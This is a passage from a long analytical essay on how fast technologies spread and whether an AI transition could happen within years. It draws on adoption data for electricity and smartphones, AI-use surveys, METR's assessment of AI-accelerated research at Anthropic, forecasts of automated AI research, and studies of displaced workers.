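This figure measures the time between an invention and its arrival in a country, and leaves out the time it then takes to reach most of the population. Comin and Hobijn also had to infer the date of arrival from the shape of each country's growth curve. Use of a new technology grows steeply at first and then levels off, so a flatter curve implies earlier adoption. In an earlier version of the paper (Comin and Hobijn 2008), they illustrate the method with merchant ships. The American curve for steam and motor ships was already quite flat early in the data, so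 they put adoption at 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Steeper curves implied 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The average therefore depends heavily on how long countries like Nigeria waited for steamships.

Comin and Hobijn left out about a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology because the estimates were implausible or imprecise. Among the rest, when one technology was invented ten years later than another, the lag between its invention and its arrival in a country was 4.3 years shorter on average. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. This acceleration began long before digital technology, and Comin and Hobijn point out that it cannot continue forever.

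Economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization have since extended the data. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, cover 31 technologies in 139 countries and find an average lag of 41 years, with huge differences between technologies:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
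| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The last row overstates the speed of adoption because the 4G data count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. How fast a technology seems to spread also depends on the date chosen for its invention. Solar power and electric cars, for example, existed for decades before they were cheap enough for most buyers. One could say that AI took more than sixty years to reach the public, counting from the first neural networks of the 1950s, or that it reached much of the world almost at once, counting from ChatGPT. On the second view, AI continues a two-century trend toward faster adoption.

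Countries also differ in how heavily they use a technology once they have it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) estimated both arrival and use for 25 technologies in 139 countries, measuring use by, for example, the number of telephone lines relative to the size of the economy. New technologies have been reaching poor countries sooner after rich ones, but the gap in how much they use them has widened, and non-Western countries on average use a technology only 47% as intensively as Western ones. By their estimate, differences in arrival and use together explain three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000, with the difference in use driving that growth in the twentieth century. If AI follows the same pattern, we will learn little about its economic effects by counting the countries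 or people that have it.

### Why factories gained little from electricity at first

Electrification shows how long a technology can be present without changing much. Inventors had a practical light bulb in 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Neither share reached half until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which Pethokoukis (2023) quotes at length in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*.

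A steam-powered factory had one huge engine. History News Network describes how owners stacked the floors of the building around it and ran every machine from drive belts that all moved at the same speed. When they first bought electric power, most replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the belts, and their workers kept doing the same jobs in the same places.

The large gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. They could then place machines in the order the work required and build lighter, single-storey factories. American manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, and David found a strong association between this surge and the spread of unit drive.

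David gives two main reasons for the wait. Replacing a steam-age factory that still worked was unprofitable, so many owners kept theirs. Engineers understood the advantages of unit drive in principle, but somebody also had to work out the details for each industry and place. That work took years, and it gradually produced enough architects and engineers with experience of the new design. Electricity also stayed expensive for a long time. By David's later figures, its real price fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, but by about 10% a year from 1912 to 1920.

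The first reason is weaker for AI. A law firm doesn't have to write off old machinery to adopt AI, as factories did with steam engines, and it can cancel a subscription at the end of the month. Cost should also delay AI less, because the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling much faster than the price of electricity did. But the shortage of experience applies fully. Nobody has spent twenty years designing hospitals or accounts departments around AI agents, and these agents keep changing, whereas architects of electric factories could rely on motors working in much the same way from one year to the next.

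One case from a century ago can't establish how long AI will take. But David's comparison had some success as a forecast. He made it when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity, and a productivity boom followed in the 1990s.

### The smartphone

Smartphones spread far faster than factory electricity, but only once a good one existed. IBM's 1994 model failed to catch on, and for years afterward the main buyers of such devices were business people. Apple released the first iPhone in 2007 and opened its App Store in 2008.

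According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), the share of American adults who owned a smartphone rose from 35% in May 2011 to more than half in January 2013 and 77% by November 2016. It has stood at 91% since 2024. Ownership is lower among older and poorer Americans, at 79% of those aged 65 and over and 80% of those with household incomes below $30,000. Worldwide, the mobile operators' association GSMA estimated in 2023 that just over half of all people owned a smartphone.

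Governments responded to suspected harms much later. France's 2018 ban on phones in schools was among the early national bans. UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, counted such bans in 30% of the world's education systems at the end of 2023 and in 40% a year later. Australia went further in December 2025 by requiring large social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to take reasonable steps face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

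Australia's online safety regulator reported that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026. The country has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts. The companies acted on a large scale, but the figure does not measure how many children opened new accounts under a false age, or whether those who stayed off social media are happier.

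Australia's law came eighteen years after the iPhone, partly because researchers still disagree about the harm. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in depression and anxiety among adolescents since the early 2010s. The timing fits, and the rise occurred in several countries. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a *Nature* review that most studies have found little or no effect, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being.

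Haidt's side reasonably answers that comparing heavy users with light ones misses harm to a whole group. If everyone in a class has moved their social life onto their phones, a child without a phone may be just as lonely. But school bans, which do affect whole groups, have not settled the matter either. A 2025 comparison of 30 English secondary schools found that pupils at schools with strict phone rules had no better mental well-being.

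Legislators had many years to deal with the smartphone, but much of that time passed without agreement on whether there was a problem. A slower spread might have helped, because by the time researchers were looking hard for harm, nearly every teenager in rich countries had a phone, and there were few without one to compare them with.

### How many people and firms use AI

OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used its products every week, or about one person in seven worldwide. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for Pew in February and found that about half used AI chatbots and 38% of employed adults used them for work. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 61% of adults under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over.

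Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mainly because researchers count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several of these estimates. The consulting firm McKinsey got the highest figure by asking 1,719 people in 97 countries whether their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp, a company that handles business payments, found that 55.9% of the American firms in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. Its sample is its own customers, who may be keener on new software than other firms.

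The US Census Bureau's survey is the best guide to AI use across American business because it is nationally representative and includes the many small firms that other surveys miss. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that in September 2023, 3.7% of firms had recently used AI to produce goods or services, rising to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the new wording raised the rate to about 18%. Figures since then are comparable with one another, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports a rise from 17.3% in the first survey with the new question to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026.

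If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by about seven percentage points every ten or eleven months, it will reach half by late 2029. If it keeps growing by the same proportion each period instead, it will reach half by mid-2028. Either would be much faster than factory electrification, which took more than twenty years to go from under 5% to half. However, using AI in one business function is a far lower standard than running a factory on electricity.

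Counting firms also understates how many workers have an employer that uses AI, since large firms adopt it more often. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms, accounting for 32% of employment, used AI in the winter of 2025–26.

Most of this use is still shallow. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, a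 useful but modest gain. Executives may not notice everything their staff do with AI, and their forecasts could be badly wrong if agents improve quickly.

AI use also varies widely between countries. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The rate ranged from about 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in richer countries and about 14% elsewhere used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in the second half of 2025. AI reached most of these countries at nearly the same time, so their differences fit Comin and Mestieri's finding that countries now diverge mainly in how much they use a technology.

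### Smartphones and chatbots compared

Pew Research Center has surveyed American adults about both technologies, which allows a direct comparison. Its *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) gives the chatbot figures.

| | Smartphones | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| First popular product | iPhone, June 2007 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| About a third of adults | May 2011 (35%) | August 2024 (33%) |
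| About half of adults | January 2013 (51%) | February 2026 (49%) |
| From launch to a third | 3 years 11 months | 1 year 9 months |
| From a third to half | 20 months | 18 months |

Chatbots reached a third of adults in less than half the time smartphones took, but then took almost as long as smartphones to go from a third to half. The two-month difference at that stage is too small to be meaningful. Smartphone ownership stayed around 45% for most of 2012 and then rose six points between December and January, so a survey a few weeks earlier or later would have changed the result. Pew also changed its chatbot question. In 2024 it asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, while in 2026 it asked whether they use them.

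Chatbots had a large advantage over smartphones at the start. A new smartphone cost hundreds of dollars, and most buyers also had to pay for mobile data, whereas ChatGPT was free and worked on the phones and computers people already had. Its early growth therefore depended a good deal on the spread of smartphones, much as the first electric appliances could spread only to homes with wiring.

Adoption also means something different for the two technologies. Someone who bought a smartphone in 2012 usually carried it everywhere and used it every day. Of the 49% of U.S. adults who use chatbots, only about half use them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). The rest include people who use them only once a month. Measured by daily use, chatbot adoption was 24% in February 2026, well below smartphone adoption in 2011.

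Chatbots may also spread more slowly among the remaining half of adults. Gottfried and colleagues found that about seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year, most often because they had no interest. If everyone who called it at least somewhat likely did start, the share of adults using chatbots would rise to about 60%. That would still be slightly faster than smartphones, which reached 55% to 58% in the year after they passed half. But people are poor at predicting what they will use, and many may end up using AI because their phone, bank or employer has built it in.

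We also learn almost nothing about organisations from the comparison. A nurse can try a chatbot during a lunch break, which is closer to buying a light bulb than to rebuilding a factory around unit drive. But a hospital that wants AI to draft its discharge letters has to connect the AI to patient records, decide who checks the letters and settle who is liable for mistakes.

### Whether slower progress would cost little

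Some supporters of a slowdown argue that if firms need many years to make use of the AI models they already have, slowing the development of better ones would give society time to adjust while losing few benefits. For example, a company that will not finish reorganising around today's AI until 2035 has no urgent need for a better model in 2027.

Suppose that 25% of firms use AI this year and 35% will next year, and that each gets one unit of benefit from today's models. Even with no new models, the total benefit would rise by 40%. Now suppose that next year's models would be 50% more useful. If every firm that uses AI could take full advantage of them at once, delaying them by a year would reduce next year's benefit by a third. If only one in ten could, the delay would reduce it by about 5%. So even when adoption is slow, the loss from delay is small only if existing users must adapt again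 before they can benefit from a better model.

Individuals often don't have to change how they work to benefit from a better model. When a developer puts one behind the same chat window, a tenant who wants help with a lease gets a better answer that day. Organisations seem to be closer to the 5% case. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from software, where agents increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases, suggests that writing code even faster would achieve little until teams changed the rest of their work. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported almost no effect after three years in which models had improved enormously. But perhaps those models weren't reliable enough to be worth reorganising around, in which case firms need better ones.

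The smartphone's history favours this second explanation. Few people had a smartphone between 1994 and 2007 because they wanted a better one than IBM's, and they were not gradually getting used to IBM's phone. If governments had frozen the technology in 1994 to let society catch up, people would have lost nearly all of its benefits. Slower progress in AI could similarly slow its adoption.

It could also have the opposite effect. A hospital might spend two years connecting a model to its records, only to find that a newer model makes the work obsolete, so it has reason to wait. If models changed less often, the hospital could expect a longer return on its spending, and its staff's experience would stay useful for longer. Surveys of current use cannot show which effect would be larger. That probably depends on whether existing models already do the task well, as with translation, or still make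 too many mistakes.

Some benefits of AI hardly depend on how widely it is adopted. One research group with a better model might find a drug that could help millions of people, and delaying the model by two years could delay the discovery by just as long. Trials and approval would still take most of the time before patients received the drug, but they cannot start until someone has found it. Bostrom's worry about lives lost while waiting is mostly about benefits like this.

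Slow adoption also complicates the case for a slowdown meant mainly to help society adapt, because it delays disruption as well as benefits. If an accountancy firm needs ten years to reorganise around AI, its accountants also have ten years before it can replace them. Slower adoption means that a slowdown would sacrifice fewer benefits, but also that the accountants would need it less. The argument works better for dangers that do not depend on adoption, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A slowdown would give defenders extra time against those dangers, while firms could go on learning to use the models they already had.

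## Whether AI could bring a major transition within a year or a few years

Steamships, electric motors and smartphones improved only as fast as human engineers could improve them. AI might improve faster because it could do much of its own engineering. Forecasts of a transition within a few years usually assume three stages. First, AI takes over AI research, so that each system helps build a better one (recursive self-improvement). It then takes over research in other fields, such as mathematics and medicine. Finally, AI and robots take over physical production, including building more chips, power plants and robots.

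Automated AI research would make models more capable sooner, automated science would bring discoveries sooner, and automated production would help get those discoveries into homes and workplaces sooner. Model capability, scientific discovery and everyday life can therefore change at very different speeds, but people often use evidence about one as if it applied to all three.

### A century of progress in a decade

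In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that all the inventions, discoveries and political changes of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would have landed on the moon in mid-1929. Scientists would have tested an atomic bomb about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to bring about as much technological progress in less than a decade as the past hundred years did.

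Their calculation compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human effort grows by about 4% a year. They measure AI effort by the number of human researchers who would be needed to do the same work, and estimate that it grows 25-fold a year. Each year, companies have about 2.5 times as much compute for running models, and better methods let the same compute run about ten times as many copies of a model of a given ability. At that rate, AI that did 1% as much research as humans would do about a quarter as much as humans a year later, and about six times as much as humans the year after that.

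Extra research effort brings diminishing returns, because easy discoveries run out and researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort must grow about 600-fold in ten years to produce a century of progress. A rough check gives a similar figure of about 500-fold. Human research effort growing at 4% a year would increase about fiftyfold in a century, and doing the same work in a tenth of the time requires about ten times that effort.

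In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, training runs have stopped growing for lack of power by the time AI matches human researchers, and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Research effort then grows only fivefold a year, but that is still about ten million-fold growth in a decade. They also allow for experiments and equipment that thinking cannot replace, which raises the growth in research effort they require to about 10,000-fold.

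The result holds even if chipmakers and power companies cannot keep up and the compute for running models stops growing. The fivefold growth combines a doubling of this compute with a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency. Over ten years, efficiency alone would raise research effort by a factor of 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500. That is far above 600 and just below 10,000, so a century of progress would take slightly more than ten years.

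The allowance for experiments is harder to defend, because it is a guess. If experiments instead matter as much as thinking and cannot speed up, then in a simple economic model, research effort grows with the square root of the amount of thinking. Ten million times as much thinking would then mean about 3,200 times as much research effort, which is still enough. But if compute also stopped growing, the increase would be only about 100-fold, and a century of progress would not fit into the decade. In a field where nobody can make progress without the result of a ten-year trial, extra thinking would not help until the trial ended.

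The decade MacAskill and Moorhouse describe begins when AI matches human researchers. They expect this within twenty years and think it could come well within ten. Their argument is mainly about how fast a transition would go once it started, so someone who expects it to start in 2045 could accept nearly all of it.

### Decisions at human speed

If technological change sped up tenfold, people still could not think, learn or negotiate ten times as fast, and many institutions would keep to fixed schedules, so the same history would not simply happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote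 that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly by letting leaders decide faster, but they give two reasons why governments cannot leave everything to the advisers. First, some dangers, perhaps including new weapons, will arrive before anyone has a superintelligence that is safe to consult. Second, some remedies work only if governments adopt them in advance. Their examples are reforms of slow institutions and agreements to share power after very advanced AI arrives. A country might sign such an agreement while it is unsure who will lead, but it would have much less reason to once it was clearly ahead.

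MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to start work early on rights for digital beings, if AIs turn out to deserve any, and on rules for owning resources in space. Mistakes in these areas could be hard to undo. A ruler who controlled an army of robots would no longer need the support of soldiers and officials, and a regime run by AI could preserve its founders' values for a very long time. To make such a regime less likely, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the chip industry across several democratic countries. Governments could begin most of this work now, whether or not anyone slows AI down.

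### What METR found at Anthropic

AI research may already be speeding up as the argument requires. The best evidence comes from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, which examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models.

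Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a checkable result, such as fixing a program so that it passes a test. Choosing which program a company should write is much less well specified.

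The public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this score 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in 2026 and no lasting change in the trend.

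METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. Its staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers described early signs that it soon might.

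In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That seems hard to reconcile with a mere doubling of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how both could be true. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her estimate has three steps:

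1. Models improve because companies use more compute and because researchers find better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and the experiments do not speed up, the work must speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
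3. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. This brings her estimate to about ten times.

The agreement between ten and twelve is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

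Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redactions. These would be particularly useful for judging whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

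Anthropic was earlier more cautious in public than its data suggested. In August it said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, by METR's calculation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

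Doubling the pace of progress would not by itself bring a transition within a year. Society would have five years before some dangerous capability instead of ten. For it to have only one, the speedup would have to keep growing.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project expects AI to bring a major transition within a few years. Its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

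Extending the recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration, gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Other simple extrapolations give dates up to mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their own, more detailed model that match METR's findings, the middle estimate was February 2027.

These dates have moved a great deal. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's estimate for when coding would be automated had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. At the time, the most aggressive version of their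 model gave a less than 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's report.

Forecasters should update on new evidence, but dates that moved about a year earlier in three months could move later again. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest influence on their new forecast, which means much of the forecast's support is secret. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 also allows for a much slower result.

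Thomas Kwa of METR published a slower forecast in February. According to METR's *Notes*, he simplified the AI Futures Project's model to eight parameters and predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research work in about 2032. He made this forecast before the assessment of Anthropic and might give an earlier date now. Slow forecasts have also done badly lately. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months generally took six to eighteen.

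Even a superhuman AI researcher might not set off an intelligence explosion. If the first generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the next, but that generation managed only a 1.5-fold improvement, progress would soon level off. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort must produce at least a doubling in AI performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the chance of this is roughly even. That makes a transition within months very uncertain, but their forecast of a century's progress in a decade does not depend on progress continuing to accelerate.

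### Bottlenecks

Training experiments are the first constraint on AI research. A researcher can now prepare an experiment in an afternoon but may still have to wait for the training run to finish, and ten quick experiments can all fail. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

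Limits on power, chips and training data are a stronger argument against a decade of rapid progress than against a year of it, because companies can still improve their methods with the chips they already have. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before they ran short of power, probably well within a decade. Chip production and a shortage of training data might also stop that growth.

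Outside AI research, the constraints vary by field. AI could speed up mathematics and computer science the most, because they need few physical experiments. Particle physicists need expensive machines, and drug researchers need patients. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. They also argue that technology as a whole could advance by a century even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, because what counts is the average across all fields. That is a fair point about total progress, but the average is a poor guide to how much people would have to adapt. A decade of brilliant mathematics and unchanged medicine would require much less adaptation than the twentieth century did.

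Factories would take longer to automate than research. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person", though they expected AI to improve it quickly. People would have to build the first good robots, so growth would start slowly. Once robots could build more robots and factories, industrial output might double every few years or even every few months.

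The price of robots would also have to fall. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to solar panels, which became more than 200 times cheaper per watt after 1976 while total capacity grew more than 100,000-fold. On average, the price fell by about 27% each time capacity doubled. If robots followed the same pattern and the total number ever made doubled every year, their price would halve about every two years. That would be very fast for an industry, but it would not bring about a transition within months.

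Narayanan's point about human trials applies here too, since more intelligence cannot make a patient's disease progress faster. Even Amodei, who is unusually hopeful about medicine, expects cures for most major diseases to take years rather than months.

Legal limits differ from the other bottlenecks because governments can remove them. Planning permission, professional licences and safety rules would slow the building of power plants and the use of AI in hospitals, giving society more time to adapt. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that authoritarian countries might expand industry faster by ignoring environmental rules, and democracies that feared falling behind might then relax their own.

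### Months or years

Progress in model capability can realistically be measured in months. The newsletter Understanding AI reports METR's estimates of the longest software tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long they take a human programmer. The estimates rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is more than ten doublings in a little over three years, or one about every four months. Together with Anthropic's assessment, this makes a large gain in capability within a year plausible, at least in work whose results someone can check.

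Scientific discovery could take months in some fields and many years in others. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, which in some ways replaces millions of years of laboratory work. But a predicted structure only helps chemists look for a drug, and any drug they find must then be tested in trials.

Little evidence supports a transformation of everyday life within months. Most firms still make only shallow use of AI, and the history of technology adoption suggests that a transformation would take years at best. The AI Futures Project's forecast for white-collar work is about what AI will be able to do, and employers would still have to put it to use. A transformation within a few years is more plausible, if AI can remove much of the work of adopting it and firms that use it well take customers from those that don't.

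A government could face urgent decisions long before most people noticed much change at work. It might have to respond within weeks to a model that can help design new weapons, while its schools and hospitals were still learning to use models released two years earlier.

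## Whether a slower transition does less harm

Even if AI could transform work within a few years, the same change might not hurt people less if it took twenty. The ideal test would compare two societies that went through the same change at different speeds, but few such pairs exist. Most of the evidence comes from people who lived through one rapid change and from economic models that hold the change constant and vary its speed.

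### Enclosure and the rate of change

The economic historian Karl Polanyi made the classic case for slowing economic change in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He describes how landlords in Tudor England fenced off open fields and commons, often to turn ploughed land into sheep pasture. Sheep need few shepherds, and landlords pulled down the houses of families who had farmed the land, though the wool trade eventually employed many people. From the 1490s to the 1640s, the Crown tried to restrain the landlords.

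Later historians called the Crown's laws against enclosure futile. Landlords packed juries with their own servants, and some escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a pasture. Polanyi replied that a law can fail to stop a change and still usefully slow it, because the rate of change is "often of no less importance than the direction". He argued that the harm depended on whether people could find new livelihoods as fast as they lost old ones, and he credited the Crown with slowing enclosure until it became "socially bearable".

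He never measured this effect, and he conceded that the laws did not seem to have seriously obstructed enclosure. *Enclosure of the English Commons* cites an estimate by Gregory Clark and Anthony Clark that common land made up perhaps a third of English land in 1500 and about 27% by 1600. A fall of about six percentage points in a century is slow, but the cause could be either that the laws worked or that landlords were in no hurry. The Crown also had mixed motives, since collecting fines from enclosers gave it some reason to let them continue. Gosling, in *Halting and reversing enclosure in the 1630s*, quotes the historian W. E. Tate, who thought that money was a major motive in Stuart policy.

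Other critics attack Polanyi's premise that Tudor England had no market economy to give displaced people new work. *Down with Karl Polanyi*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, cites research showing that complex labour and farm markets already thrived in medieval England. Mayhew, in *Markets to Market to Protection*, finds major errors in Polanyi's book but thinks such critics often misread it, since Polanyi never denied that earlier societies had markets. If displaced farmers could find work more easily than Polanyi believed, the Crown's delays did less good than he claimed.

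Polanyi's comparison between the speed of loss and the speed of adjustment is still useful. In a foreword to a later edition of his book, the economist Joseph Stiglitz applies it to Russia after communism, where output fell by almost half after rapid market reforms. Speed was only part of the problem, because Russia also lacked the laws and institutions that markets need. Poland also reformed quickly but recovered much sooner.

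### A worked example

Suppose that AI eliminates 100,000 jobs and that other work can absorb 20,000 people a year. If the jobs vanish evenly over one year, 80,000 people are out of work at the end of it, and the last of them finds a job four years later. Together they spend 200,000 worker-years unemployed, an average of two years for each lost job. The total falls if the losses take longer:

| Time over which the jobs vanish | Most people out of work at once | Worker-years of unemployment |
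|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 years | 60,000 | 150,000 |
| 3 years | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 years | 0 | 0 |
| 10 years | 0 | 0 |

Each year added to the transition prevents 50,000 worker-years of unemployment, until the transition takes five years. Slowing it further prevents no more unemployment, because people already find work as fast as they lose it. If other work could absorb 100,000 people a year, even the one-year transition would cause no unemployment.

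The example assumes that new jobs exist, that they are as good as the old ones, and that workers move into them at a steady rate no matter how fast the old jobs disappear. Past disruptions rarely fit these assumptions.

### How displaced workers have fared

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied how surging Chinese imports affected 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They compared places whose industries faced heavy Chinese competition with places whose industries did not. American demand could have affected both imports and jobs, so they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the effect of China's growing productivity. An extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. They attributed about a quarter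 of the fall in American manufacturing employment in those years to Chinese competition.

The harm also lasted. The same economists reported in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) that the import surge levelled off around 2010, but employment and incomes in the most exposed places were still depressed in 2019. Lehr and Restrepo infer in *Optimal Gradualism* (2024), from related data on workers' earnings, that only about 1.8% of affected workers moved to undisrupted work each year. At that rate, half of them would still not have moved after 38 years. This is strong evidence that people adjust slowly, but it also suggests that delaying the imports by two or three years would have helped little.

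Telephone operators faced a more sudden change. Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the national network, one city at a time. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities that adopted it at different dates. After a city adopted it, the number of young women working as operators there fell by 50–80%.

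Young women who reached working age later were no less likely to have a job, because clerical and service work grew and much of it went to newcomers. But ten years later, the women who had already been operators were more likely than operators in other cities to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

Automating the country's telephone exchanges took decades, but a city's operators could lose their jobs all at once. AI could likewise spread slowly through a country while individual employers replace whole departments in a month. Advance notice may protect workers better than a slow national transition, since a company that stops hiring three years before it automates will have fewer people to dismiss.

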